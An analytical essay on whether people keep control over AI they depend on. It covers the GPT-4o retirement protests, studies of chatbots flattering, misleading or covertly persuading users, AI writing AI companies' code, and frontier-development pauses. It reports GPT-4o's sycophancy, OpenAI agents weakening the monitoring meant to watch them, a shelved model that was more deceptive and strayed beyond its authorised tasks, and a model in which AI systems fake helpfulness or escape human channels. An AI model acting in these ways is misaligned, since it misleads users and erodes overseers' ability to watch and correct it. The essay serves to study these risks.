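### How small is 0.1%?

*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts 0.1% of daily users at about 100,000 people. The Wall Street Journal said the number could be in the hundreds of thousands.

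The 0.1% figure also understates demand. Only people who paid at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat. If 5% of users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that from September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch emotional conversations to a different model, whatever the user had selected. Altman had said that how long GPT-4o stayed would depend on usage, but OpenAI controlled how easy the model was to use.

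Still, 2% is a small share, and OpenAI could afford to lose those users. At $20 each, 100,000 subscribers bring in $2 million a month. Wu cites an estimate that ChatGPT's phone apps alone earned $20.3 million in May 2024. August 2025 was different because GPT-4o had been the default until GPT-5 replaced it, and OpenAI could hardly have known how many subscribers would leave. In Emerson's terms, the company depended much less on GPT-4o's users by February, so they had less power over it.

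### Why they did not just switch

The users' dependence on GPT-4o is harder to measure. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts from the August protest. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user who had named the chatbot Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

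For someone who thinks this way, a more capable model is no substitute. Lai argues that such users could not imagine moving their companion to another company's service, so protest was the only response left. Wu's larger collection of 61,846 posts, from August 2025 to March 2026, fits this argument, since only 2.3% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping it, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent.

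Both researchers collected posts with the protest's hashtag, so people who quietly switched to GPT-5 are missing from their data. The posts Lai collected came from only 381 accounts. Posts also can't show how much people lost in the long run. Wu found that posting peaked around the final retirement and then declined, which could mean that people recovered, gave up or left.

Some users tried to recreate GPT-4o for themselves through OpenAI's API. On 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that had matched the one in ChatGPT, although an older version from November 2024 remained. Users could not download the model and run it themselves, as American companies do with Chinese models, because OpenAI had never released GPT-4o's weights.

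### Did the model defend itself?

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after users opposed its first retirement. A member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as Roon called the model "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. Users' wish to keep the model doesn't show that it defended itself by recruiting them. For that, it must have behaved differently because it faced retirement. Researchers could test this by giving it the same conversations with and without news of its retirement, and checking whether the news made it flatter users more or ask them for help.

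The protest can be explained without any such behaviour. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates of GPT-4o on their choices. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew one update because it was too flattering. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, citing The New York Times, reports that managers overrode an internal warning about an update's flattery because they cared more about how often users came back.

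OpenAI could have produced a model that people would fight to keep without planning to, by repeatedly choosing the answers people preferred, just as early harvesters unintentionally spread tough-eared cereals. Some of GPT-4o's manner has outlasted the model. OpenAI says that feedback from people who wanted it back "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality. By then, though, the company was acting more like a modern wheat breeder, deliberately keeping the warmth while trying to reduce users' emotional reliance.

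Most of what happened was customer pressure. Platformer compares the protest to the uproar that changes to Facebook used to cause. OpenAI gave in when customers complained, then held firm six months later, when fewer of them were using the model. The psychiatrist Andrew Gerber told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the attachment didn't surprise him, because people also have strong feelings about cars and houses. Unlike a car or a house, though, GPT-4o could tell its users they were right, so it could affect what they believed as well as how much they liked it.

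### Conversations that people rate highly

In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto looked for this kind of influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They distinguish three ways a conversation could leave someone less in charge of their own life: by distorting what they believe, replacing their judgement of right and wrong, or leading them to act against their values. They mostly measured the *potential* for these effects, because a transcript seldom shows what a person values or does next.

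One Claude model filtered out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger Claude model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe in each of the three categories. For beliefs, failing to correct a wrong statistic counted as mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot counted as severe.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

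The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. To study users' ratings, they used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations in which people had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down.

| What the conversation could distort | Conversations with signs that it did | Ratings when the potential was moderate or severe | Ratings when there were signs of actual harm |
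|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.048% | above average | above average |
| Judgements of right and wrong | none found | above average | below average |
| Actions | 0.018% | above average | below average |

People who regretted what they had done gave lower ratings. People who had apparently come to believe something false gave higher ratings, probably because they didn't know it was false. A company that relied on these ratings could therefore miss harms that users hadn't noticed.

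Training on approval doesn't have to make this worse. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to get a model to take over someone's judgement, and generated 32 answers to each. They then picked the best answers using one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training. This did not much change how often the answers were harmful. However, Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and picking answers by raw thumbs-up clicks might have had a worse effect.

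All these rates are rough. They come from one company's product, and the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they missed anyone who regretted following Claude's advice but never told it. People who click a rating button may also differ from those who don't. The researchers report that over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Users' ratings also don't show that people liked a conversation *because* it misled them, since they had no more honest version to compare it with.

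### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

An experiment can test influence more directly. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which it openly argued against their view.

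The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. A finer scale based on three questions showed a slight effect. The one open conversation shifted support by 21 points.

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never came across the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to make it come up more. But lack of opportunity can't be the whole explanation, because even among people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. A passing remark seems to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

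Participants also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased when it covertly tried to persuade them, and they were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A chatbot that repeatedly slipped in arguments against its own replacement might therefore make people more eager to replace it.

This is reassuring about secret arguments, at least when a chatbot is simply instructed to make them. But Velez and colleagues did not train a model to be persuasive, and they tested only one issue. Their participants had also used the chatbot for just a few weeks, whereas some users had talked to GPT-4o for well over a year.

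The experiment is less informative about a chatbot's manner. Basic income came up in one conversation in thirty, but a chatbot can be warm or flattering in every reply, whatever the topic. Warmth and flattery also contain no false claim or political argument for an auditor to find. Training on approval probably favours agreement over argument. When Velez and colleagues gave covert and openly persuasive chatbots the same opening messages, software that predicts users' preferences scored the covert chatbots' replies higher. A model trained on approval might make users reluctant to give it up while hardly changing their politics.

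Arguments could matter more once a retirement is in the news, because users then raise the subject themselves. A chatbot that argued against its own replacement would be having an open conversation, the kind that moved opinion by 21 points. In a side experiment closer to this situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot was told to be positive came away with a better opinion of social media, and part of the effect remained three weeks later. People who love or hate a particular model would presumably be harder to persuade.

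### A wish that the tool helped to form

The freedom to replace a tool is a weaker safeguard if the tool affects what its user wants. A subscriber attached to GPT-4o had practical control, since she could have cancelled in a minute, but her attachment made her unlikely to try.

Suppose a user rates GPT-4o's help at 60 and a new model's at 70, but GPT-4o's familiar warmth is worth another 20 to her. That brings GPT-4o to 80, so she stays with it. Her choice is sensible if the 20 stands for company she would still value after thinking it over. But if she mistook flattery for insight, the flattery has helped keep GPT-4o in use. Her subscription and thumbs-up clicks would look the same in both cases.

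Suppliers could also abuse this argument by dismissing any complaint as a result of the product's influence. Many of the protesters had ordinary reasons to object. One told OpenAI that losing GPT-4o without notice was a huge blow to a creative business. In Wu's collection, 29% of the posts that gave a reason appealed to users' rights or questioned whether the decision was legitimate. These objections concern how OpenAI treated its customers, and they could be valid even if GPT-4o had flattered all of those customers.

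To separate the two cases, researchers could randomly give new users either a warm model or an equally useful but plainer one, then offer everyone a better replacement some months later. If users of the warm model refused the replacement more often, the model's warmth would be the cause. The researchers could then take the warm model away for a few months and ask the people who had refused whether they wanted it back. If some still did, there would be some reason to trust their judgment about what they want. If others were relieved to be without it, that would be harder to interpret, because people also stop minding the loss of things they can't have, and because they would have spent months talking to the replacement, which has a trained manner of its own.

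## AI companies that rely on AI to build AI

AI companies decide which models to train, release and shut down, so nobody has more selection control over AI than they do. OpenAI, for example, could retire GPT-4o over its users' objections. But these companies also use their models to build the next ones, and each has rivals doing the same, so it is less clear that they could stop using AI this way.

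### How much of the work AI does

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. The true figure may be a little above 80%, because Anthropic's records miss some of Claude's code and some of the remaining lines come from other software. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI produces most of the code at major AI companies. That would include OpenAI, but Amodei runs Anthropic and may not know exactly how its rivals work.

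In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. That estimate is probably too high as well, since the programmers in METR's first experiment thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

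AI's contribution to research is harder to measure than the code it writes. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

In another project, Claude agents designed their own experiments on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored them by how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it, using about $18,000 of computing. However, the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

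Claude is not as good at choosing what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, showed Mythos Preview the work up to that point, and asked it for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to what the researcher did 64% of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude can often improve on a bad decision, but a company that always followed its advice would lose many good ones.

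In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). By the company's account, Claude doesn't lead the other 74%, so people have not handed over most of the decisions about what the next model will be like.

### Reviewing eight times as much code

Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent an hour a day checking other people's code. Checking eight times as much code with the same care would take eight hours a day. The engineer could delay everyone's work, skim the code, or hand the checking to a faster reviewer, such as an AI.

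Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that reviewers are reading the code before approving it. But a company in a hurry will want to remove a bottleneck, and Anthropic already has an automated Claude reviewer that reads proposed changes before they are merged. When the company tested it on old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website.

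Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, so Claude is clearly useful as a second reviewer. Using it as the only reviewer would be riskier, because Claude wrote most of the new code and a reviewer built from a similar model may overlook the same faults as the writer.

Anthropic also reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than a year ago. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Another copy of Claude judges each session and counts it as a success if Claude clearly did the job without needing correction. The rate would therefore rise if Claude improved, but it could also rise if staff stopped noticing its mistakes.

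Counting how often people let an agent act without approving each step would have the same problem. Someone who approves two hundred steps without reading them supervises less than someone who approves none but tests the finished work. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks for no clear reason and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is one person's remark, but an approval count would not measure such confusion.

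Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how well they oversee their agents, how much of the research AI does, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators check its figures from inside the company. The evaluators would learn most about oversight by planting faults in Claude's code and seeing who catches them.

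### Turning down a new model

In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held something back.

| Company | What it held back | For how long | What it could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November | Its earlier models |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Its existing models, for research and everything else |
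| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days | All its earlier models |

Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. Refusing to release it was a fairly large sacrifice, because OpenAI had already built it.

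Anthropic stopped earlier, at pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. It put off pretraining from November to January because it had decided that its next models needed better alignment and security than it could then offer. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident had prompted the delay.

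As an experiment, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, put these measures into its mathematical model of AI progress. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days in the model, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research. What its researchers learn in November and December can go into the AI model they start training in January, which presumably makes up for much of the late start.

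The 14-day wait matters more because it applies to every new frontier model. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. These estimates are very uncertain, but all are far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thought could greatly reduce the danger.

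The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says the 14-day promise amounts to slowing down to 85. That seems about right for the amount of time it would gain. A small refusal is still some evidence of control, since it shows that managers can give such an order and have it carried out. Testing this is worthwhile, but it is a poor guide to whether the company could stop development in time to avoid a disaster.

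### Working without the old models

During all three pauses, the companies kept using the models they already had. According to Gould and Bostock, the 14-day wait has so little effect because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The pauses therefore show how much a company loses without its newest model, but not whether it could manage without any.

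METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The researchers spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed some 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises a tentative estimate that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

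Suppose Anthropic used to make 100 units of progress a year and now makes 200. If AI is responsible for 80 of the extra 100 units, the company would make 120 without it, a loss of 40%. Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the current pace is from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one. With the same 80% share, the loss would range from 7% to 52%.

Even the middle figure is probably too low. Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI when they made the 100 units, and they would lose that too. The calculation also assumes that they could go straight back to their old way of working. One employee had not written any code for about five months, and the programmers in METR's second experiment often refused to work without AI, even for pay.

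The loss would vary a lot between tasks. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the cause in about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that people would have needed two to three days. In April 2026, Claude also made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so without AI the company would most likely have tolerated the errors.

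Normally, this sort of loss only slows the company down. Having to give up its models because it could no longer trust them would be much more serious. Anthropic warns that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could get worse as models build their successors. Suppose it discovered that Claude had been putting hidden faults into the company's code. Staff would want to check everything Claude had written, but the automated reviewer would also be Claude, so they would have to check by hand. If they could do that twice as fast as they used to write code, checking one quarter's output would take a year.

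Anthropic could use a competitor's model for help, much as the Pentagon moved from Claude to ChatGPT. That would work only if the competitor agreed and its model did not have a similar fault. Anthropic would also have to give that model information about how it builds Claude.

### What rivals add to the cost of stopping

Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If it alone stops all work for six weeks, it loses half its lead. If it alone stops for six months, it falls three months behind. If everyone stops for six months, it keeps its lead. How much the company loses by stopping depends on whether its rival stops too, although its formal control over its own models is the same in every case.

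Amodei wrote that only a few months usually separate the leading American AI companies, and that their lead over Chinese models is seldom longer than 6 to 12 months. He therefore called a six-week delay "very substantial". That is hard to reconcile with Lifland's estimate, because if the delay sets Anthropic back by only two or three days of progress, it can't shrink the company's lead by much. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. One morning's trading is little evidence of why people bought, but it gives no sign that investors saw the delay as a sacrifice. So far Anthropic has shown that it can pause with little loss, but not whether it could sustain a pause long enough to matter.

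In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic doubts that a pause by one company alone would do much good, because it would change which company is in front without giving the world a way to decide what should happen next. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers did too, and if each could check that the others had stopped. Checking would be hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. A developer that secretly continued could take the lead.

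Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely. But Anthropic would make that judgment itself, and it would have a large financial incentive to conclude that AI could be built safely.

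Lifland draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about an international agreement. If China still chose to race, he would favor resuming development as slowly as possible without losing.

Each company would lose less by stopping if all of them observed the same limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. No company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures in reply. He also noted that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning,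 the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems by trial and error. A company could therefore stay within the pretraining limit and still make its models more capable through reinforcement learning.

Rivals may not be free to make such agreements, either. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need the government's support. He puts more faith than most in competition. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. This may well work for practices that help with recruiting, but it is less likely to persuade a company to give up its lead.

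### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic published a report in August 2026 on the dangers of its own models. METR reviewed the part about misalignment in October. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or how it had trained the models. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Monitoring is one of the safeguards that would have to improve, and OpenAI said in October that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to watch them.

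People can be safe from a model they have little control over if it is too weak to do serious damage. That safety decreases as models improve, and Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from the July models was low. This time, METR added that those models might plausibly have already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning of danger from automated research.

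Outsiders can't easily check these conclusions. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies but depends on them for access to their data. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. Competition therefore makes it harder for the public to find out how fast a company is moving, as well as harder for the company to slow down.

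## What the cases share and where they differ

AI companies and farmers both direct something they could hardly give up, so control and heavy dependence can evidently go together. Measuring how much people rely on something is therefore an unreliable way to tell whether they have lost control of it. The answers to the five questions for the eight cases are as follows.

| Case | Who decides which versions persist? | What would each side lose by leaving? | Who can detect and punish poor service? | Who has changed to suit the other? | Who is better off than alone? |
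|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and cereals | People, since they began deliberate breeding | People: much of their food. Maize: everything | People | Cereals in their genes, people in their numbers and habits | Both in numbers, though early farmers' health suffered |
| Plants and their partners | Partly the plant: legumes halve the reproduction of idle bacteria | Legumes: nitrogen, unless fertilised. Acacia ants: food and home | Legumes; for acacias the evidence is thin | Acacia ants in their digestion, if one group's finding holds | Usually both |
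| *Paramecium* and its algae | The host | Host: often its life. Algae: nothing, if the water is rich | The host | Often the host, which can no longer live alone | The host; the algae only where life outside is harsh |
| States and their citizens | Voters in democracies, rulers elsewhere | Citizens: a great deal. The state: less, once oil or AI replaces them | Citizens, by voting, striking or revolting | States, if needing taxpayers led them to offer a say | Mostly both, so far |
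| Doctors, programmers and their AI tools | AI companies; employers choose among products | Doctors: little that lasts, so far. Programmers: speed. Suppliers: revenue | Users, where mistakes come to light | People, in habits and perhaps in skills | Users mostly, though results for doctors are mixed |
| The Pentagon and Anthropic | Anthropic for Claude, the Pentagon for what it uses | Pentagon: seven months of switching. Anthropic: a small contract, or billions if contractors leave too | Both, at a price | The Pentagon, in how its staff work | Both, until they fell out |
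| GPT-4o's users and OpenAI | OpenAI | Users: a companion or a work tool. OpenAI: few customers by 2026 | Users, but only together | The model, through training on approval; users, by growing attached | Some users gained and others came to harm |
| AI companies and their models | The companies | Companies: perhaps 40% of their pace, or more. Models: no agreed answer | The companies, less reliably as the code piles up | Both: training shapes models, and staff stop writing code | The companies; for models, unclear |

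Both sides benefit in almost every case, so the last column hardly distinguishes the cases. They do differ in the column on losses, but those differences don't match the ones in the column on who decides. In all four cases that involve particular AI products, a company decides which models exist, whatever their users want.

### Asking one question at a time

A group can depend heavily on something and still control it. A leafcutter ant colony dies without its fungus, yet the workers weed out the bad parts of it. Their control is crude, but the ants control the fungus far more than it controls them. Being able to leave easily doesn't guarantee control either. A subscriber could cancel ChatGPT in a minute but had no say in whether GPT-4o remained available.

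Mutual benefit is no better as a test. In the model of captured microbes, a victim had 7 offspring if it stayed with its captor and 6 if it lived outside, but it would have had 10 if there had been no captors. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* builds a theory of bargaining on a similar distinction. A party's baseline is what it would have if the two had never met (the 10), and its disagreement point is what it gets if they meet and can't agree (the 6). Bargaining guarantees a party only its disagreement point, so a settlement can be peaceful and acceptable to both sides and still leave the weaker one worse off than if they had never met.

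Asking who has adapted to whom shows how a relation developed, but the relation may have changed since. American farmers had bred horses to suit their needs for generations before tractors arrived. The United States then lost most of its horses and mules, according to the same paper. Tractors changed how much farmers needed horses without changing the horses, so no one could have predicted the decline by studying the animals' bodies.

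Selection control looks more promising, and biologists commonly use something like it to define domestication. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich apply this test to AI and conclude that it is still domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop and release. They add that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". People bred the American Bully XL, and an army could breed AI for killing. Selecting for some traits may also produce many others that nobody wanted.

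In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) think this understates the problem, because testers can judge a complex AI system only by its outward behaviour and so are likely to miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders selected dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That is true, but a badly bred dog can hurt only the people near it, whereas a company may run millions of copies of a badly trained model before anyone notices the fault.

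A power to select also has to be usable in practice. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) gives the example of central banks, whose independence is acceptable partly because legislators can change a bank's mandate and occasionally do. The legal power to override a bank would be worth very little if nobody could use it.

That leaves sanctions. The US government punished Anthropic about as hard as a customer can, and Anthropic kept its two restrictions. A penalty can hurt the other party without changing its behavior, or it can change the wrong behavior. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) give an example in which people limit the copying of AI systems they judge to be self-serving. Helping people slows a system's growth by 10%, faking helpfulness slows it by 15%, and escaping human-run channels slows it by 20%. Evaluators misjudge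 one in ten of the systems that neither fake nor escape.

If the penalty is a 10% cut in growth, openly selfish systems still grow fastest. At 30%, the helpful ones do. At 90%, the fakers do, because they always pass the evaluation, while one helpful system in ten is penalized by mistake. Helpful systems grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. If faking slowed growth less than helping did, no penalty would make helpful systems grow fastest. The numbers are invented, and real fakers would sometimes get caught, but the example is a good reason to check what a sanction produces instead of how severe it is.

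### Three conditions together

None of these questions is enough on its own to identify control, but three of them make up for each other's weaknesses. A party directs another if it actually uses its power to select, if its sanctions change the other's behaviour in the way it wants, and if it can refuse or replace the other at a loss that is bearable and not much greater than the other side's. Selecting without evaluating well rewards those who only appear to do what is wanted. A threat to leave isn't credible if leaving would ruin the party making it. A party that can leave but can't influence what happens afterwards can escape the other but doesn't direct it.

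Growers can change varieties without giving up cereals, so cereals only seem to break the last condition. Everyday control depends on the loss from the smallest step that would bring a different result, such as buying other seed, digesting some of the algae or moving to another company's model. Unequal losses matter only if the party with less to lose can withhold something, and OpenAI, unlike wheat, can do so.

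The larger loss, from doing without every version, is the decisive one if all versions have the same fault, so an observer needs both figures. People can reduce either loss in advance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists independent fallback systems, staff who still know the job, and rehearsed procedures for switching. These measures are expensive and look wasteful in years when nothing goes wrong.

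### Four ways to rely on something

Most people who say that they "rely on AI" could be in any of four situations, and the remedies differ.

People may be directing a tool they could do without. For example, losing accounting software would only inconvenience an accountant who can switch to another program or go back to a spreadsheet.

People may be directing something they can't do without, as wheat breeders do and as AI companies probably do for now. They can still correct faults in one version at a time. A fault in every version is more worrying, so it is sensible to keep some ability to work without any of them.

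Two parties may depend on each other about equally, so each has some influence but neither directs the other. A government that needs its taxpayers, for example, has to bargain with them, and they with it. Such a balance doesn't necessarily protect outsiders, since Leopold and Loeb depended on each other and together murdered a boy.

Or one party may depend on another that hardly needs it and that it can't direct. Citizens without a vote in a rich oil state are in this situation, and so are acacia ants if the tree's nectar really disables their digestion. They may live well, but only under conditions the other party sets.

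A balanced relation can become lopsided even if the weaker side does nothing differently. In the model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, an AI that doesn't care about people leaves them resources only because it needs what they contribute or because they could damage it in a conflict. Both the contribution and the damage are fractions of what the AI could produce. People remain as well off as they were before AI only if the sum of these fractions exceeds the share of all resources they need for that standard of living.

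Suppose people need a 25% share to stay as well off as before. If the AI would lose 30% of its output without their contribution, and they could destroy another 10%, their leverage is 40% and they could get a deal that meets this need. If their contribution shrinks to 10% of output, their leverage falls to 20%, and the AI wouldn't accept any deal that gives them enough. How much people rely on the AI isn't part of this calculation. AI may also make each unit of land or energy go further, which could help people by reducing the share they need.

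### Where biology stops helping

The same situations occur among ants, algae and wheat, but "control" means less there because the partners have no wishes that could prevail. When a legume shuts down an idle nodule, it isn't acting on anyone's behalf. Biologists can still measure which partner limits the other's reproduction and which dies when they are separated.

Evolutionary success is also a poor stand-in for what people want. Boudry and Friederich mention that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the weight of all mammals on Earth. Cattle have done very well by that measure, but hardly anyone would want their children to live as cattle do.

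AI also differs from any crop or microbe because people design it and companies own it. Engineers can plan large changes, borrow ideas from competitors and throw out a whole design, and a court can order a company to stop. Boudry and Friederich argue that the more foresight guides an evolutionary process, the less reason we have to expect the selfishness that evolution produces in the wild. They accept that it would be dangerous for AI systems to copy themselves without supervision, which they call "going feral".

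This difference may not last. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) describes a future in which people decide which systems get computing power, while the systems themselves design their successors. People would then be more like breeders choosing from a litter than engineers working from a drawing. Biology would become a better guide to AI as people did less of the designing.

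Boudry also claims that deceiving people doesn't affect a deployed chatbot's future spread, so it has no stake in deceiving them. GPT-4o is a partial exception, because pleasing its users, sometimes with flattery, helped keep it in service longer.

Ownership raises the question of who ought to be in control, which biology can't answer. In a statement on the work of Müller and colleagues, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says that the reproduction of AI must stay under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". This would give whoever was at the centre firm control over selection, and everybody else might be no better placed than the citizens of an oil state.

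### Wanting to need each other

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) treats mutual dependence as the aim. Chakraborty argues that obedience is the wrong thing to ask of AI, because people's instructions are often incomplete or in conflict and following them literally can do harm. Chakraborty instead proposes "conditional mutualism under governance". People would rely on AI for things like memory and prediction, AI would rely on people for energy, data, maintenance and legal permission, and institutions would keep the arrangement fair and reversible. The claim is only that lasting partnerships need similar conditions in biology and in human–AI relations, not that AI is a species.

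Chakraborty simulated such a society with and without governance. An index of coexistence, with a maximum of about 1, reached 0.99 under moderate governance, 0.32 with none and 0.35 with too much. In a larger set of runs with different starting points, 52.5% ended in coexistence and 40.5% in domination by AI. The rest stagnated, with little benefit to anyone. Runs that began with highly developed AI tended to end in domination.

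These are runs of a simplified model, as Chakraborty says, and the numbers don't come from any real society. Heavy governance scored low partly because the index counts the AI's own development as part of success. It prevented domination as well as moderate governance did, so someone who cared mainly about human control might accept its slower progress and greater conflict.

Lo and Zhao give qualified support to the hope that AI's need for people offers some protection against human extinction. In their model, AI systems sometimes fail together, and people help to restore them. If AI can't recover without that help, it can't drive humanity to extinction, because fewer people means fewer repairs and the AI population shrinks too.

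However, it doesn't make AI helpful. If a helpful system makes people richer, its unhelpful competitors also benefit from that wealth without contributing to it. Helpfulness spreads only if people direct their repairs to the systems that helped them. That takes effort, and anyone who leaves it to others still enjoys the results, so people may gradually stop doing it.

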